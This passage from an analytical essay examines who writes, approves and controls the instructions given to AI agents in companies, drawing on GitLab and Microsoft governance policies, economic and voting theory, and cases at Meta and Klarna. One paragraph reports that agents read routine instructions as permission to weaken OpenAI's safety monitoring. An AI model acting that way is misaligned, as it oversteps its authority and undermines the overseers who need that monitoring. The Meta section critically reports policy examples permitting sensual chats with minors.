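Case workers therefore lose discretion, as they did in the Netherlands, but only part of it passes to the people who write the specification. The rest goes to the model, and how the model interprets instructions depends largely on the provider's training, which the retailer cannot edit. A company's writers and its model provider then share what the economists Aghion and Tirole call real authority, meaning effective control over a decision, even though the provider knows nothing about the individual case.

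Specification writers also have less control over results than the Dutch designers had. A person could trace a decision tree to work out what it would do with any application, which nobody can do with a prompt. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) lists sensitivity to small changes in wording among the known weaknesses of language models. An editor who only tidies a sentence may therefore change who gets a refund. Agents may also retrieve the right policy and still mishandle the case, as they often did in the service-outage experiment.

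Writers can take back some of the discretion by defining terms. If finance defines a faulty product as one that stops working in normal use within two years, the model has less to decide. Each definition makes the agent more predictable but also more rigid, like the Dutch systems. The thesis of Bovens and Zouridis holds best for agents with detailed if/then specifications and worst for agents given a statement of goals and a set of tools.

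### Quiet repairs

Case workers also protected organizations from their own bad rules. Adler and Borys describe a company, certified under the ISO 9000 quality standard, in which engineers wrote the procedures and workers had to sign them like contracts, but found covert ways around them. Meyer and Rowan noticed the same skill in organizations with many rules for show, where colleagues highly value people who can break the rules to get things done. A bad rule does limited harm in such a workplace, because clerks come across it at different times and some ignore it. The worry is that agents will apply the rule in every case as soon as somebody publishes it.

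Agents don't always apply a rule, as the compliance figures for coding agents show, but their lapses are a poor substitute for a clerk's judgment. Suppose the retailer gets 10,000 refund requests a month, and the 30-day rule produces an absurd result in 200 of them, perhaps because the courier recorded the wrong delivery date. Clerks who waive the rule in 140 of those cases leave 60 customers with a bad result. An agent that follows the rule 90% of the time, and departs from it at random, leaves 180 customers with a bad result. It also ignores the rule in 980 of the 9,800 cases where the rule was fine.

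These figures are invented, and a real agent's departures would not be random. A capable model may well notice an impossible delivery date. Xu and Wu's experiment gives mixed evidence on this, since their coding agents mostly followed an outdated file until they were given an added instruction to trust the code. Agents may therefore be able to make the repairs that clerks made without waiting for authorization, but only if someone who writes their instructions authorizes it.

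Employees who quietly work around a bad rule also hide it from the people who could correct it, and the outcome depends on which employee handles the case. The Dutch officials who gave girls smaller grants were using the same discretion as a clerk who forgives a late return. When an agent turns away 180 customers for the same wrong reason, the pattern is easier to find in the transcripts, and a single edit to the agent's instructions can end it. This helps only if somebody reads the transcripts and can get the instructions changed.

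Agents can be too obedient, as discussed so far, but they can also read permission into instructions that nobody meant to grant it. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents had taken routine instructions as permission to weaken its safety monitoring. Employees stretch instructions too, but they usually know the purpose behind them and have a job to lose. In *Reliable agent engineering should integrate machine-compatible organizational principles*, Xian, Gabison and colleagues (2025) recommend using organization research to design agents but warn against treating agents as human staff, since agents lack human experience and do not keep consistently to an assigned role over long exchanges. A specification writer has to guard against both overly literal and overly permissive readings, and the older research on rules mostly helps with the literal ones.

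### Rules that workers help to write

The clerks know where the refund rule fails, which is a reason to ask them before an agent takes it over. Gouldner's representative rules were those that both workers and managers helped make and regarded as their own. Adler and Borys found a more recent example at NUMMI, a car plant in Fremont, California, that used Toyota's methods. Workers there timed their own jobs and wrote the standard procedure with their supervisors. The plant had no separate staff of methods engineers. When a worker deviated from the procedure, managers concluded that either the worker needed training or the procedure needed revising. At the ISO 9000 company, by contrast, a worker said of the engineers' procedures that "it's not like we get to discuss it with them".

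Adler and Borys call procedures like NUMMI's "enabling" and those like ISO 9000's "coercive". Enabling procedures explain the reason for each step and help people recover when something goes wrong. The paper develops a theory from examples and does not compare results across plants. It is also mainly about employees' attitudes, and an agent's cooperation does not depend on whether anyone consulted it. Consulting employees is still useful when writing instructions for an agent because of what they know. For example, a clerk can explain that couriers often record the wrong delivery date, and the writer can then tell the agent to check the tracking record first. Clerks who expect the agent to replace them may share less.

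Germany's Works Constitution Act lets employees elect a works council to represent them, and on certain subjects the employer cannot act without the council's agreement. Section 87 lists many of these subjects, including rules on order and conduct in the workplace, and the introduction and use of technical devices designed to monitor employees' behavior or performance. Courts apply the monitoring provision to any device capable of such monitoring, whatever the employer intends. If the two sides cannot agree, a conciliation committee decides. Section 87 does not apply where a statute or a collective agreement already settles the matter.

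Section 95 covers guidelines for choosing whom to hire, transfer, regrade or dismiss. The works council must consent to these guidelines, and in establishments with more than 500 employees it can demand that the employer draw them up. Subsection 2a, added in 2021, applies both rights even when the employer uses artificial intelligence to draw up the guidelines. An employer that has a model write its criteria for choosing among job applicants therefore still needs the council's consent.

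These rights depend on whether a rule affects employees, regardless of whether they know the work it governs. In January 2024 the Hamburg labor court rejected a works council's request to stop an employer's guidelines on using ChatGPT. It held that the guidelines concerned how employees did their work, which section 87 leaves to the employer, and that the employer had no way to monitor employees through the private accounts they used. If the retailer were German, its works council could insist on negotiating over an agent that scores clerks' chats with customers. It would normally have no such right over the refund window the agent applies to those customers, so what the clerks know about late parcels would get into the specification only if finance asked them.

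## How companies assign the right to write and approve instructions

Even if finance asks the clerks about late parcels, someone has to decide whether to add the clerks' answer to the agent's instructions. GitLab, which sells software for developing and managing code, publishes its rules for such decisions in its employee handbook.

### GitLab's rules

GitLab's *Prompts are Process* compares a prompt to a process, which is a set of instructions that people follow repeatedly to get a consistent result. A prompt does the same job for an AI, so GitLab treats every reusable prompt, skill and agent as company process, whichever tool holds it. Everyone in a role should work from the same instructions, colleagues should be able to see and discuss each change, and someone must be responsible for keeping the text correct and current. GitLab calls a prompt kept in one employee's private notes "shadow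 process", even if it works well.

GitLab then argues that a department's processes together determine how it operates, which is for the department's leader to decide. A leader who can't change how the department works by changing a process has lost control of its strategy. For example, a head of sales who wants a new way of judging which customers to pursue can edit the skill that all her salespeople use to prepare for calls, and the edit reaches each of them the next time they prepare. If each used a private prompt instead, she would have no single text to edit, and announcing the new method wouldn't change their prompts.

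Who owns a process depends on whom it serves.

| Scope | What belongs there | Owner |
|---|---|---|
| Function | The work of one department, such as sales or marketing | The department's executive |
| Repository | Using or changing one particular repository | The repository's maintainers |
| Company | Work that all departments share, such as summarizing meetings | The most suitable central office |

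An "AI Transformation Owner" keeps the canonical version of a department's prompts and skills. This person works in the department rather than the central technology team, turns the executive's decisions into edits, and reviews what colleagues have built and want others to use. Despite the title, this person is the maintainer, and the executive is the owner in the sense used here.

A skill belongs in a repository only if it directly concerns using or changing that repository. If people who never open the repository would find the skill useful, it belongs to a department or to the whole company. For company-wide processes, the central office circulates an early version and revises it quickly as comments come in. No single executive has to approve it. The central technology team looks after any process that has no obvious owner.

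Employees who want others to use something they have built must answer five questions:

1. Whose process does it contain? If the answer is "mine", it isn't ready.
2. Which of the three scopes does it belong to?
3. Who is the owner, and is that owner ready to take it on?
4. Can colleagues review it and follow its versions?
5. Does the owner want the work done this way?

Anyone who can't answer all five questions has only a prototype. The owner may adopt it, or reject it because it conflicts with the leader's plans or because other changes are more urgent. Either way, the builder keeps the personal version.

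These rules are hard to apply to the retailer's returns skill. The support team wrote it, so the head of support would own it, but the 30-day figure in it belongs to finance. So the skill belongs to both teams, but GitLab's scheme gives each process only one owner. The retailer could split the text so that support owns the steps and finance owns the number.

GitLab also expects an employee to check the AI's output before using it with customers. A salesperson adjusts the call notes before the call, and an account manager checks a customer summary before sharing it. The refund agent, however, answers customers directly, so a mistake in its canonical text reaches them without an employee checking it. GitLab wants heavier review for processes that involve customer commitments, sensitive data or regulated work, and it occasionally lets only administrators create them. GitLab's page describes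 these policies but gives no results showing how well they work.

### Central building and open publishing

GitLab calls its approach "guided creation". Anyone may build and experiment, but a personal tool becomes a shared process only after an owner reviews it. GitLab considered and rejected having a central team build everything while everyone else only used the results. It also rejected publishing whatever anyone built to everyone by default.

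Suppose a clerk at the retailer wants a skill that tells the refund agent to check the courier's tracking record before it rejects a late return. Under central building, she files a request and waits for people who have never handled a return to build it. Under open publishing, she writes the skill herself and the agent may load it the next day, along with another clerk's skill that waives the refund window for regular customers. Under guided creation, she can use her skill in her own work at once, and the support department decides whether the agent should use it with customers.

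Building agents centrally gives a company one place to make changes, but the builders know less about the work than the people who do it. GitLab rejected this approach because it wanted to keep employees' energy for experimenting. Letting employees publish instructions openly uses their knowledge of the work, but anything they write can become company practice before anyone accountable has agreed to it. GitLab worries that a hundred people could spend six months learning from an agent with no owner to do something their leader never wanted.

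GitLab rejects the complaint that its rules add bureaucracy, because one edit to a skill with an owner updates it for every user at once. This doesn't speed up the approval of new proposals, though. If one person reviews every proposal in a department, the queue can be the same as if a central team built the skills. GitLab is willing to loosen its rules for departments whose review habits it trusts, which would help.

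### Permission to build and permission to act

Microsoft's *Empowering employees and protecting your organization through agent governance* describes a scheme in which oversight of an agent depends mostly on what it can do and how many people can use it. An employee's agent that only looks up company documents needs no review, although the IT organization will take it down on request. Agents that can change records or take other actions need more scrutiny. To enter the company-wide catalog, a custom agent must pass reviews for security, privacy, accessibility and responsible AI, plus a review of the environment it was built in. Microsoft deletes an employee's personal agents when the employee leaves. A team's agents can stay, but the team has to keep confirming that it is accountable for them.

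Like GitLab, Microsoft distinguishes personal agents from team agents, but its rules apply to the whole agent rather than just the instruction text. Microsoft counts custom instructions among an agent's "knowledge sources", along with document libraries and websites. Under these rules, an employee could build a lookup agent whose instructions misstate the leave policy and share it by link without anyone having to review it first. Some approval comes from outside management. European works councils also reviewed Microsoft's agent for employees' IT, personnel and facilities questions because it can access sensitive personal information.

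The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), written with the consulting firm Capgemini, allocates decisions for each deployment of an agent. The company must name someone to decide each of these matters:

- the agent's role and scope
- how much authority it gets
- whether the risk is acceptable
- who supervises actions with serious consequences
- whether to allow a material change

Typically, the department that uses the agent defines its job and answers for the results. Engineers build the technical limits, experts in the work define acceptable performance, and risk, compliance and legal staff approve the delegation. The company records this in an authorization profile. The deployment owner and a separate risk owner must both approve the draft profile before anyone implements it and sign again before the agent goes live.

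A second signature guards against an owner who is too attached to the agent, though it takes up another person's time. The World Economic Forum's scheme also differs from GitLab's in when it requires formal approval. GitLab's review begins when an employee wants others to use a tool, while the World Economic Forum's scheme requires authorization once an employee's agent starts to interact with company systems, work across teams or take consequential actions. If a clerk built an agent for her own use that could issue refunds, it would need authorization under the World Economic Forum's scheme but would not trigger GitLab's review for wider rollout.

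Neither Microsoft nor the World Economic Forum specifies who writes an agent's instructions. The World Economic Forum counts prompts among the ways to shape an agent's behavior, but it recommends governing agents through limits that software can enforce. Under its scheme, the retailer would know who decides that the agent may refund up to $150, but not who may write the instruction "make things right".

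Australian government guidance also leaves open who may write an agent's instructions. In June 2026 the Digital Transformation Agency (2026) announced an addendum on agents to the government's technical standard for AI. The Australian Government requires its agencies to make a human accountable for their agents' decisions, including those an agent reaches on its own over many steps. Agencies must also define each agent's role, goals and constraints. An accountable official could meet these requirements and still let a contractor write the instructions.

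How many of its own rules a company has to write depends on its industry. For *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 senior practitioners about AI in software engineering. In defense and car-making, regulators and standards bodies set most of the rules. One bank had its own policy that a human must stay involved in every AI system. Business software firms without a regulator had to write their own rules, often while employees were already using the tools. A manager of a national government's digital platform reported that 94% of staff used generative AI daily while the policies were still being written. The interviewees were not a representative sample, but their accounts make it doubtful that many organizations have rules as detailed as GitLab's.

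### Who edits the files in practice

The best data on who writes instructions come from public code repositories. In *Toward an Evidence-Based Template for Agent Instruction Files*, Shanto, Islam and colleagues (2026) collected 3,387 instruction files from 1,000 GitHub repositories, half above the median in popularity and half below. The files came in four formats: AGENTS.md, CLAUDE.md, and the files read by GitHub Copilot and the code editor Cursor. The researchers also had edit histories for 448 files.

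One person usually did nearly all the recorded editing. On average, the most active author made 96% of the edits to an AGENTS.md file, 91% to CLAUDE.md and to Cursor's files, and 89% to Copilot's. The median file in every format had a single author.

The averages are high partly because many files were edited so few times. About 40% of the files had only one recorded edit (34% to 48%, depending on the format), and whoever made that edit counts as having made 100% of them. A rough correction using the study's figures still puts the top author's average share at about 93% or 94% for AGENTS.md files with more than one edit.

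A more serious problem is that the histories come from a dataset that contains only pull requests submitted by AI coding agents. Pull requests are proposed changes that others can review before they take effect. The histories therefore omit any edit that a developer made directly. The "author" of a recorded edit may also be someone who asked an agent to update the file and accepted its wording, so the 96% may partly measure who runs the agents.

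Few of the files name anyone responsible. On average across the four formats, about 19% had a section on ownership or contacts, and AGENTS.md had the highest share at 26%. Developers don't seem to be adding many such sections. In the edit histories, Shanto and colleagues counted 959 new headings on building and running the software but only seven on ownership. A project may record its owners elsewhere, such as in the CODEOWNERS file that GitLab relies on, and a contact for the code may not be the person who decides what the instructions say.

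Unclear ownership matters more if a project has several instruction files. Among the more popular repositories with any instruction file, 42% had them in more than one format. In Dawarich, an app that records where its users have been, AGENTS.md requires agents to check JavaScript formatting with Prettier, while CLAUDE.md requires Biome. Two annotators compared 386 pairs of sections on the same topic from different files in the same repository. In 62 pairs (16.1%), an agent would behave differently depending on which section it followed.

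That figure is easy to overinterpret, because the annotators found no pair of instructions that an agent could not follow together, and half of all the pairs applied to different parts of a project, where different instructions may be right. Shanto and colleagues found no evidence that having one dominant author, or different authors for different files, caused the divergence.

These repositories differ from companies in other ways. Many open-source projects have only a handful of contributors, and in some the person who edits the instructions also runs the project, with no executive above them. The files mostly cover build commands, project structure and coding rules, which the people who edit them understand. A refund agent's prompt, by contrast, contains decisions made by finance and legal staff who may never open the file. A small group probably does most of the editing at companies too,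 since only some employees have access, but companies mostly keep their edit histories private.

### Why the maintainer often decides

An executive can officially own a specification while its maintainer decides what it says. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, explain how this happens even when nobody breaks a rule. In their model, the person with formal authority, which is the right to decide, can lack real authority, which is effective control over decisions, because someone else is better informed.

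Suppose the retailer's finance director has formal authority over the refund rules, and a maintainer proposes the wording. At first, neither knows what each possible version would lead to. The director finds out with probability E, which depends on how much time she spends on it. The maintainer finds out with probability e. If the director knows, she picks the version she likes best, whatever the maintainer proposes. If she doesn't, she approves his proposal, because choosing blindly could do serious damage. The maintainer therefore decides when he knows and she doesn't, which happens with probability (1 − E)e.

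If the director is informed 20% of the time and the maintainer 90% of the time, the director decides in 20% of cases and the maintainer decides in (1 − 0.2) × 0.9 = 72%. That 72% is the maintainer's real authority, although the director could overrule him in every case. In the other 8%, neither of them knows enough, and nothing changes.

She could take back control by studying the prompts more closely, but then he would have less reason to study them himself. Let B be the value to her of her favorite version, and let α, a number between 0 and 1, be the fraction of B that she gets on average from his favorite. Before subtracting the cost of her time, she can expect

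EB + (1 − E)eαB.

The maintainer works until the burden of a little more effort equals (1 − E)b, where b is what he gains from getting his favorite version. As E rises, his findings count less often, so he puts in less effort, e. The table uses invented numbers, with B = 100 and effort that falls in proportion to 1 − E.

| Director informed (E) | Maintainer informed (e) | Her expected benefit if α = 0.8 | Her expected benefit if α = 0.5 |
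|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 77.6 | 56 |
| 0.6 | 0.45 | 74.4 | 69 |

When their interests are close (α = 0.8), she does better by checking less, even if her time costs nothing. When their interests are further apart (α = 0.5), she does better by checking more closely, unless her time costs more than 13.

The finance director could also give the maintainer formal authority. He would then work harder, since nobody could overrule him, but she would lose control of the choice. Aghion and Tirole expect managers to delegate decisions that matter little to them, that they can trust a subordinate with, or that they know little about. By that reasoning, the finance director should let the engineer decide how the agent looks up an order, but set the refund window herself. GitLab leaves formal authority with the executive but puts the maintainer inside the department, where he presumably shares more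 of its goals than a central engineer would, which corresponds to a higher α in the model.

Overload and urgency both shift real authority to subordinates, and both are common with agents. An executive who owns two hundred prompts has little time for each, so E is low for all of them. Urgency makes a manager more likely to approve a proposal after only a brief look. The World Economic Forum similarly worries that people who supervise agents may start approving things routinely when they have too many checks to make. In Aghion and Tirole's model, however, a firm always gains from some overload, because a busy manager can credibly promise not to interfere.

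The model may also help explain why shadow process persists. Subordinates whose interests differ from their manager's may withhold what they know in case she uses it to overrule them. A salesperson with an excellent private prompt may have a similar reason not to share it, since under GitLab's rules somebody else will control the shared version. GitLab tries to reduce this reluctance by letting builders keep their personal versions and encouraging them to keep contributing.

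The conclusion that an uninformed manager simply approves depends on assuming that her subordinate's favorite option never leaves her worse off than doing nothing. Aghion and Tirole note that if some options would leave her worse off, she can refuse to approve anything until he gives her verifiable information that rules them out. A finance director who never reads a prompt could still demand proof that the agent won't refund purchases from last year.

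Shanto and colleagues' 96% fits this account but doesn't confirm it, because their data record who edited a file, and an executive could have dictated every word. Aghion and Tirole concede that real authority is hard to measure. They suggest counting how often a manager overrules a subordinate, while allowing for proposals the subordinate never made because he expected a refusal. A company that keeps its prompts under version control could count how often an owner changed or rejected what the maintainer proposed.

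### When a model writes the instructions

At GitLab, the person accountable for a process need not be the one who writes it, so a language model could write the text that is approved. Shanto and colleagues tested how well a model can reconstruct what developers wanted. They derived a template of 16 topics from the files they had collected and asked OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini to write instruction files covering those topics. For each repository, the model received a short summary, the programming language, the repository's popularity and the file format. In the version the researchers checked by hand, it also received three example files from other repositories.

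They compared 278 of its sections with what the developers had written. None contradicted the developers, but only 54 (19.4%) fully preserved their intent. Another 170 (61.2%) captured the general purpose but dropped or weakened some requirements, and 54 (19.4%) were missing.

The test was hard for GPT-4o-mini, a weak model from 2024, because it could neither read the code nor ask anyone a question. A current agent with access to the whole repository would probably do much better. The more lasting problem is that a generated file can look complete when it isn't. Given the template and the examples, the model included an ownership section in 97% of its files, compared with about 19% of the files in the original collection, but it probably had no way to know who the owners were.

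In *Evaluating AGENTS.md*, Gloaguen, Mündler and colleagues (2026) tested whether generated instruction files help coding agents. They gave four agents real programming problems with no instruction file, a generated one or one that developers had written. An earlier abstract reported that instruction files generally reduced success and raised costs by more than 20%. In the current version, generated files slightly lowered the success rate and developers' files slightly raised it, but neither effect was statistically significant. Both kinds made the agents take more steps and cost more to run. The agents generally followed the files, which led them to test more and explore more of the code.

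*Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) also found that context files had no effect on success. It tested two agents from different providers with no file, with the full AGENTS.md in every prompt, and with notes that the agent could look up when needed. The agents failed because they couldn't write the required code, and knowing more about the repository didn't help. The paper cites research by Lulla and colleagues in which AGENTS.md files made agents faster, so the evidence on cost is mixed.

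These experiments provide little evidence about who should write a refund policy. They measured whether code passed its tests, and an agent can learn much of what it needs for that by reading the repository. But it can't work out from the retailer's order records that finance chose 30 days for refunds rather than 45. Gloaguen and colleagues recommend that instruction files contain only specific requirements that the code doesn't already show. Those are the requirements a model is least able to supply unless somebody tells it what the company decided.

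AI drafting also weakens the case for approving a maintainer's proposal without checking it. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a subordinate who has learned nothing admits it and proposes nothing, so a proposal is a sign that the subordinate investigated. With a language model, a maintainer who has learned nothing can still submit two pages of fluent instructions. Suppose the maintainer would catch a given mistake in the draft 50% of the time and the finance director would independently catch it 20% of the time. The probability that both miss it is 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4.

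A telecommunications architect whom Bosch and colleagues interviewed wants one AI system to write code and a different one to write the guardrails that check it, for the same reason that developers shouldn't be the only testers of their own work. The retailer could likewise bar the model that drafts its refund agent's returns skill from writing the test cases for that skill. The Australian Government recommends that agencies keep records of prompts that agents create. A record like this would at least let the finance director find out which sentences of her refund policy an agent had written.

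## How departments that disagree produce one specification

At the invented retailer, finance owns the refund policy, but the refund agent also follows clauses that counsel, support and marketing wrote. GitLab's scheme gives each process one owner, which doesn't help four departments agree on a shared text. Older research on firms suggests that departments often never agree and that companies tolerate the disagreement.

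### The firm as a coalition

Richard Cyert and James March argued in *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963) that a company is a coalition of people who want different things. "People (i.e., individuals) have goals; collectivities of people do not," they wrote. The members keep bargaining over what the company should pursue, and official goals stay vague enough for everyone to accept. *Content and process* (Gaba and Joseph, 2023) reviews the research that followed and lists other ways companies function despite the conflict. Managers attend to one goal at a time, and each department decides matters in its own field. Companies also keep some slack, meaning spare money, time or staff, so they can meet several demands without choosing between them.

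Before it had an agent, the retailer could accommodate each department without anyone deciding whether customers or margins mattered more. In November, marketing wanted happy customers, so supervisors told the clerks to be generous. In January, finance looked at the losses, and supervisors told the clerks to be strict. Counsel got involved only when a customer threatened to sue. Each supervisor had a small budget for vouchers, so an argument over $15 never reached the finance director.

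An agent reads the goals of finance, marketing and legal together in every conversation, and it makes decisions that used to belong to separate departments. Those departments can no longer postpone an argument with a vague phrase such as "make things right", because the agent has to act on the phrase in every case. Gaba and Joseph mention that routines have been described as a truce, in which people do their parts without having agreed on the goal. Writing a routine down for an agent can end the truce, because somebody has to choose the words.

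The retailer could rebuild some of the old methods by giving the agent holiday instructions that expire on January 1, or its own voucher budget. It would have more trouble writing down how managers trade one goal against another, because that can depend on circumstances. Gaba and Joseph describe a study in which airlines responded more strongly to poor safety when profits were also low, apparently because managers then feared for the company's survival. An agent with a fixed ranking of safety and profit would not reproduce that pattern. This research covered managers, not agents, so the idea that a shared text makes unresolved conflict harder to tolerate is an inference from how agents work.

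### Three consistent departments, one contradictory text

Suppose the retailer tries to settle its policy on late deliveries by letting three departments vote on each clause. Under clause P, a delivery five days late is the retailer's fault. Under clause Q, customers get cash when the retailer is at fault. Under clause R, customers get cash when a delivery is five days late.

| | P: five days late is our fault | Q: our fault means cash | R: five days late means cash |
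|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Finance | Yes | No | No |
| Support | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Finance admits fault but would rather send vouchers than cash. Support blames the courier but thinks the retailer should pay cash for its own mistakes. Each department's position makes sense on its own, but the majorities adopt P and Q and reject R. The agent therefore gets a specification in which late deliveries are the retailer's fault, the retailer pays cash when it is at fault, and late deliveries get no cash. Legal and finance make up the majority for P, and legal and support make up the majority for Q, so only legal accepts both.

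List and Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, use the term "discursive dilemma" for cases in which a group's majority views on separate questions conflict with its majority view on the conclusion. Legal scholars had already noticed the problem in courts with several judges. Two of three judges may find that a contract was valid, and two may find that the defendant breached it, though only one believes both and would hold the defendant liable. In List and Pettit's more extreme case, three employees decide whether to give up a raise to pay for a safety device. Different majorities agree that the danger is serious, that the device works, and that the loss of pay is bearable, but all three employees vote against the sacrifice because each doubts a different point.

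List and Pettit prove that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They ask for a procedure that turns the members' views into one collective set of views and meets three conditions:

- **Universal domain:** it works for every combination of views, as long as each member's own views are consistent and complete.
- **Anonymity:** it gives no member's views special weight.
- **Systematicity:** it treats every clause by the same rule, so the result for a clause depends only on who accepts that clause.

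The collective views must also be complete, consistent and deductively closed. They are complete if, for every clause on the list, the group adopts either the clause or its denial. They are deductively closed if the group adopts every clause on the list that its other adopted clauses imply. No procedure can meet all these requirements for every group.

The theorem concerns two propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its denial. The refund case fits if the departments agree beforehand that late deliveries get cash if and only if P and Q both hold, so that R is equivalent to "P and Q". The votes then show why a different way of counting wouldn't help. Two departments accept P, two accept Q, and two accept the denial of R. A procedure that treats all departments alike and all clauses alike must therefore adopt all three or reject all three. If it adopts them, the text contradicts itself.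 If it rejects them, it must adopt R because it has rejected R's denial, but R implies both P and Q, which it has also rejected.

Few companies vote on their prompts clause by clause, but they can still end up with contradictory clauses by approving them at different times. List and Pettit imagine a political party that promises lower taxes in January and more defense spending in June, each by majority vote, and in September has to decide whether to cut other spending. A specification also grows through separate decisions, and the people who approve the latest edit may not have the earlier ones in mind. Instruction files in public repositories also diverge, although Shanto and colleagues could not trace the divergence to differences in authorship.

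### What each way out costs

A group can avoid the contradiction only by giving something up. The departments could vote on the premises, P and Q, and let R follow from them. Customers with late parcels would then get cash, although two of the three departments oppose it. Finance believes P but has a reason to vote against it, because P would then fail and nobody would get cash. The departments would also have to agree on which clauses are premises. Legal might start from who is at fault, while finance might start from what the retailer can afford to pay and work backward, and List and Pettit find nothing in the clauses that settles this disagreement.

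If the departments vote on the outcome alone, R fails and the agent refuses cash, but the departments in the majority have different reasons. Finance thinks the retailer is at fault and owes a voucher, while support thinks it is not at fault. The agent therefore has no agreed reason to give a customer who asks why, and no rule for a parcel that arrives on time but crushed. The departments would have to vote again on every new kind of case, which general rules were meant to avoid.

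Giving one office the decision produces a consistent text if the office itself is consistent. But it violates anonymity, because the other departments' views count only if the office chooses to listen. The departments would also argue over which office decides, since legal would pay cash and finance would not. List and Pettit describe a milder version, in which the office steps in only when the votes contradict each other, and members can appeal. They note that directors in many companies implicitly have this kind of authority.

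The retailer could instead keep all the clauses and rank them, which gives up systematicity. If P and Q come first, customers get cash. If the refusal of cash comes first and Q second, they override P, and the agent should stop accepting blame for late parcels. The departments can foresee these results, so they are likely to fight over the ranking as hard as they fought over the clauses. The agent would also still have contradictory instructions and would have to apply the ranking correctly.

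Discussion sometimes removes the need to choose between these. If counsel convinces support that the retailer is responsible for its courier, support accepts P and therefore R, and all three clauses get a majority. More generally, majority voting gives consistent results if an odd number of departments can be lined up so that, on each clause, all the supporters are on one side and all the opponents on the other. The original votes don't allow this because support is alone on P, finance on Q and legal on R, so all three departments would have to be at the two ends of the line.

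Requiring more than a simple majority also prevents contradictions. With three clauses to settle, each needs more than two-thirds of the votes, which for three departments means all of them. None of the clauses has unanimous support, so none would be adopted. List and Pettit worry that a group with such a rule could rarely act. But an agent will answer the customer whether or not the departments have agreed, so any gap in the specification leaves the decision to the model.

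For a refund agent, the milder version of giving one office the decision probably has the fewest drawbacks. The departments keep their say on most clauses, and somebody can resolve a contradiction before customers run into it. But somebody has to notice the contradiction first, and a department that checks only its own clauses won't.

### Meta's chatbot standards

Several departments at Meta approved a specification, but the company disowned parts of it once reporters asked about them. The document, "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", ran to more than 200 pages. Meta's staff and contractors used it to judge which chatbot answers were acceptable when they built and trained the company's AI products. An August 2025 Reuters investigation, which appeared in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, found that the document listed approvals by legal, public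 policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist.

The standards allowed chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children, though not to describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. They banned hate speech but made an exception that let the assistant write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people. After Reuters asked about the passages on children, Meta removed them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them erroneous and inconsistent with Meta's policies, which he said prohibit sexualized role play between adults and minors. He said Meta had not revised other passages Reuters had flagged.

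If Stone is right, Meta had a general policy and a book of examples that contradicted each other, and the people training the chatbots were using the examples. Meta treated the policy as canonical only after a reporter had compared the two.

The approvals show that several departments had a chance to object before the document went into use, but not that anyone in them had read the passage about children. Suppose each of four reviewers has a 50% chance of noticing a bad example on a page they read. If all four read every page, there is about a 6% chance that they all miss it. If they divide the pages among themselves, the chance rises to 50%, though the document has the same four signatures. A lawyer may also look only for liability and an engineer only for rules that can't be implemented, each assuming that the ethicist is checking for harm to children.

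In a letter to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, the US senator Edward Markey (2025) instead treated the approvals as part of the evidence that Meta had no regard for child safety. But the approvals don't show whether the departments knew what they were accepting or never looked at it. Markey also asked how Meta added examples to the document and who approved each one. The answers would be much better evidence of what the departments knew than a list of signatories is.

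Court documents later showed that Meta's departments had disagreed about romantic chatbots well before the Reuters investigation. New Mexico's attorney general had sued Meta over harm to children on its platforms, and in January 2026 his office filed internal Meta emails and messages. According to Reuters' *Meta CEO Zuckerberg blocked curbs on sex-talking chatbots for minors* (2026), these documents indicate that Zuckerberg approved giving minors access to AI companions that safety staff had warned were capable of sexual interactions.

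Aaj TV's *Zuckerberg blocked AI chatbot sex limits for minors, court says* (2026), a longer version of that story, describes the messages. In January 2024 the head of child safety policy, Ravi Sinha, wrote that he did not consider it advisable or defensible to build romantic under-18 characters for adults. The global safety head, Antigone Davis, agreed that staff should push to block them. According to a summary of a meeting that February, Zuckerberg wanted rules "less restrictive than proposed". In March an employee wrote that staff had pushed hard for parental controls but the leaders of the generative AI group had refused, "stating Mark's decision".

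Meta says the state picked its documents selectively. Stone pointed out that, according to the same filing, Zuckerberg directed that younger users should not have explicit AIs and that adults should not be able to create under-18 AIs for romance. The cited documents contain other people's accounts of what Zuckerberg wanted, but no messages from him, and employees were apparently acting on such accounts at the time. When the person with formal authority decides by word of mouth, whoever reports the decision gains some of the real authority.

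According to the state, Meta dealt with its internal disagreement by letting one office decide. This avoids contradictions but doesn't protect against a bad decision. If Zuckerberg's preferences made the rules work against their purpose, that would be capture. The messages are about AI companions and parental controls, so they can't establish who put the disputed passages into the standards.

The lawsuit was mostly about Meta's social media platforms. According to the New Mexico First Judicial District Court's *Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law, and Judgment, Order, and Decree* (2026), a jury found 75,000 violations of the state's Unfair Practices Act and set the maximum penalty of $5,000 for each, or $375 million. The jury had to count the minors who used a platform because Meta had not properly informed them of its risks, or who would not have used it had they known. After a second phase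 before a judge, the judgment came to $942 million, according to the case briefing *State of New Mexico v. Meta* (2026). The judge also found that users interact with Meta's chatbots in a sexualized way, citing an expert's testimony on how adults and adolescents can misuse them. That finding concerns what the chatbots could do and doesn't establish which department was responsible for their rules.

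### Conflicting aims or poor work at Klarna

When an agent serves customers badly, it can be hard to tell whether the company's aims conflicted or the agent was not good enough. Klarna is an example, as its chief executive admitted that cost-cutting had hurt its service.

LaCroix (2026), in *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem*, distinguishes three sources of misalignment between an AI system and the people it serves. The system's formal objective may fail to capture what they want, they may lack information about what it is doing, or they may want different things from one another. These can occur separately, so a system may perform almost perfectly and openly and still serve one group at the expense of another.

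Klarna's chief executive blamed the weight the company gave to costs. A more accurate agent with the same priorities might also have disappointed customers, so his concession is better evidence of a badly chosen trade-off than of a weak model. It is much weaker evidence of a conflict between departments, because finance and service staff may have disagreed about the trade-off, or they may all have accepted it until customers complained.

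Klarna could find out why customers were badly served by comparing the answers they complained about with the instructions in force at the time. If the agent broke its instructions, it did poor work. If it followed them and customers were still badly served, the instructions reflected the wrong aims. If the instructions required both short conversations and complete answers but didn't rank them, Klarna had left the agent to resolve the conflict.

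### Agents with several principals
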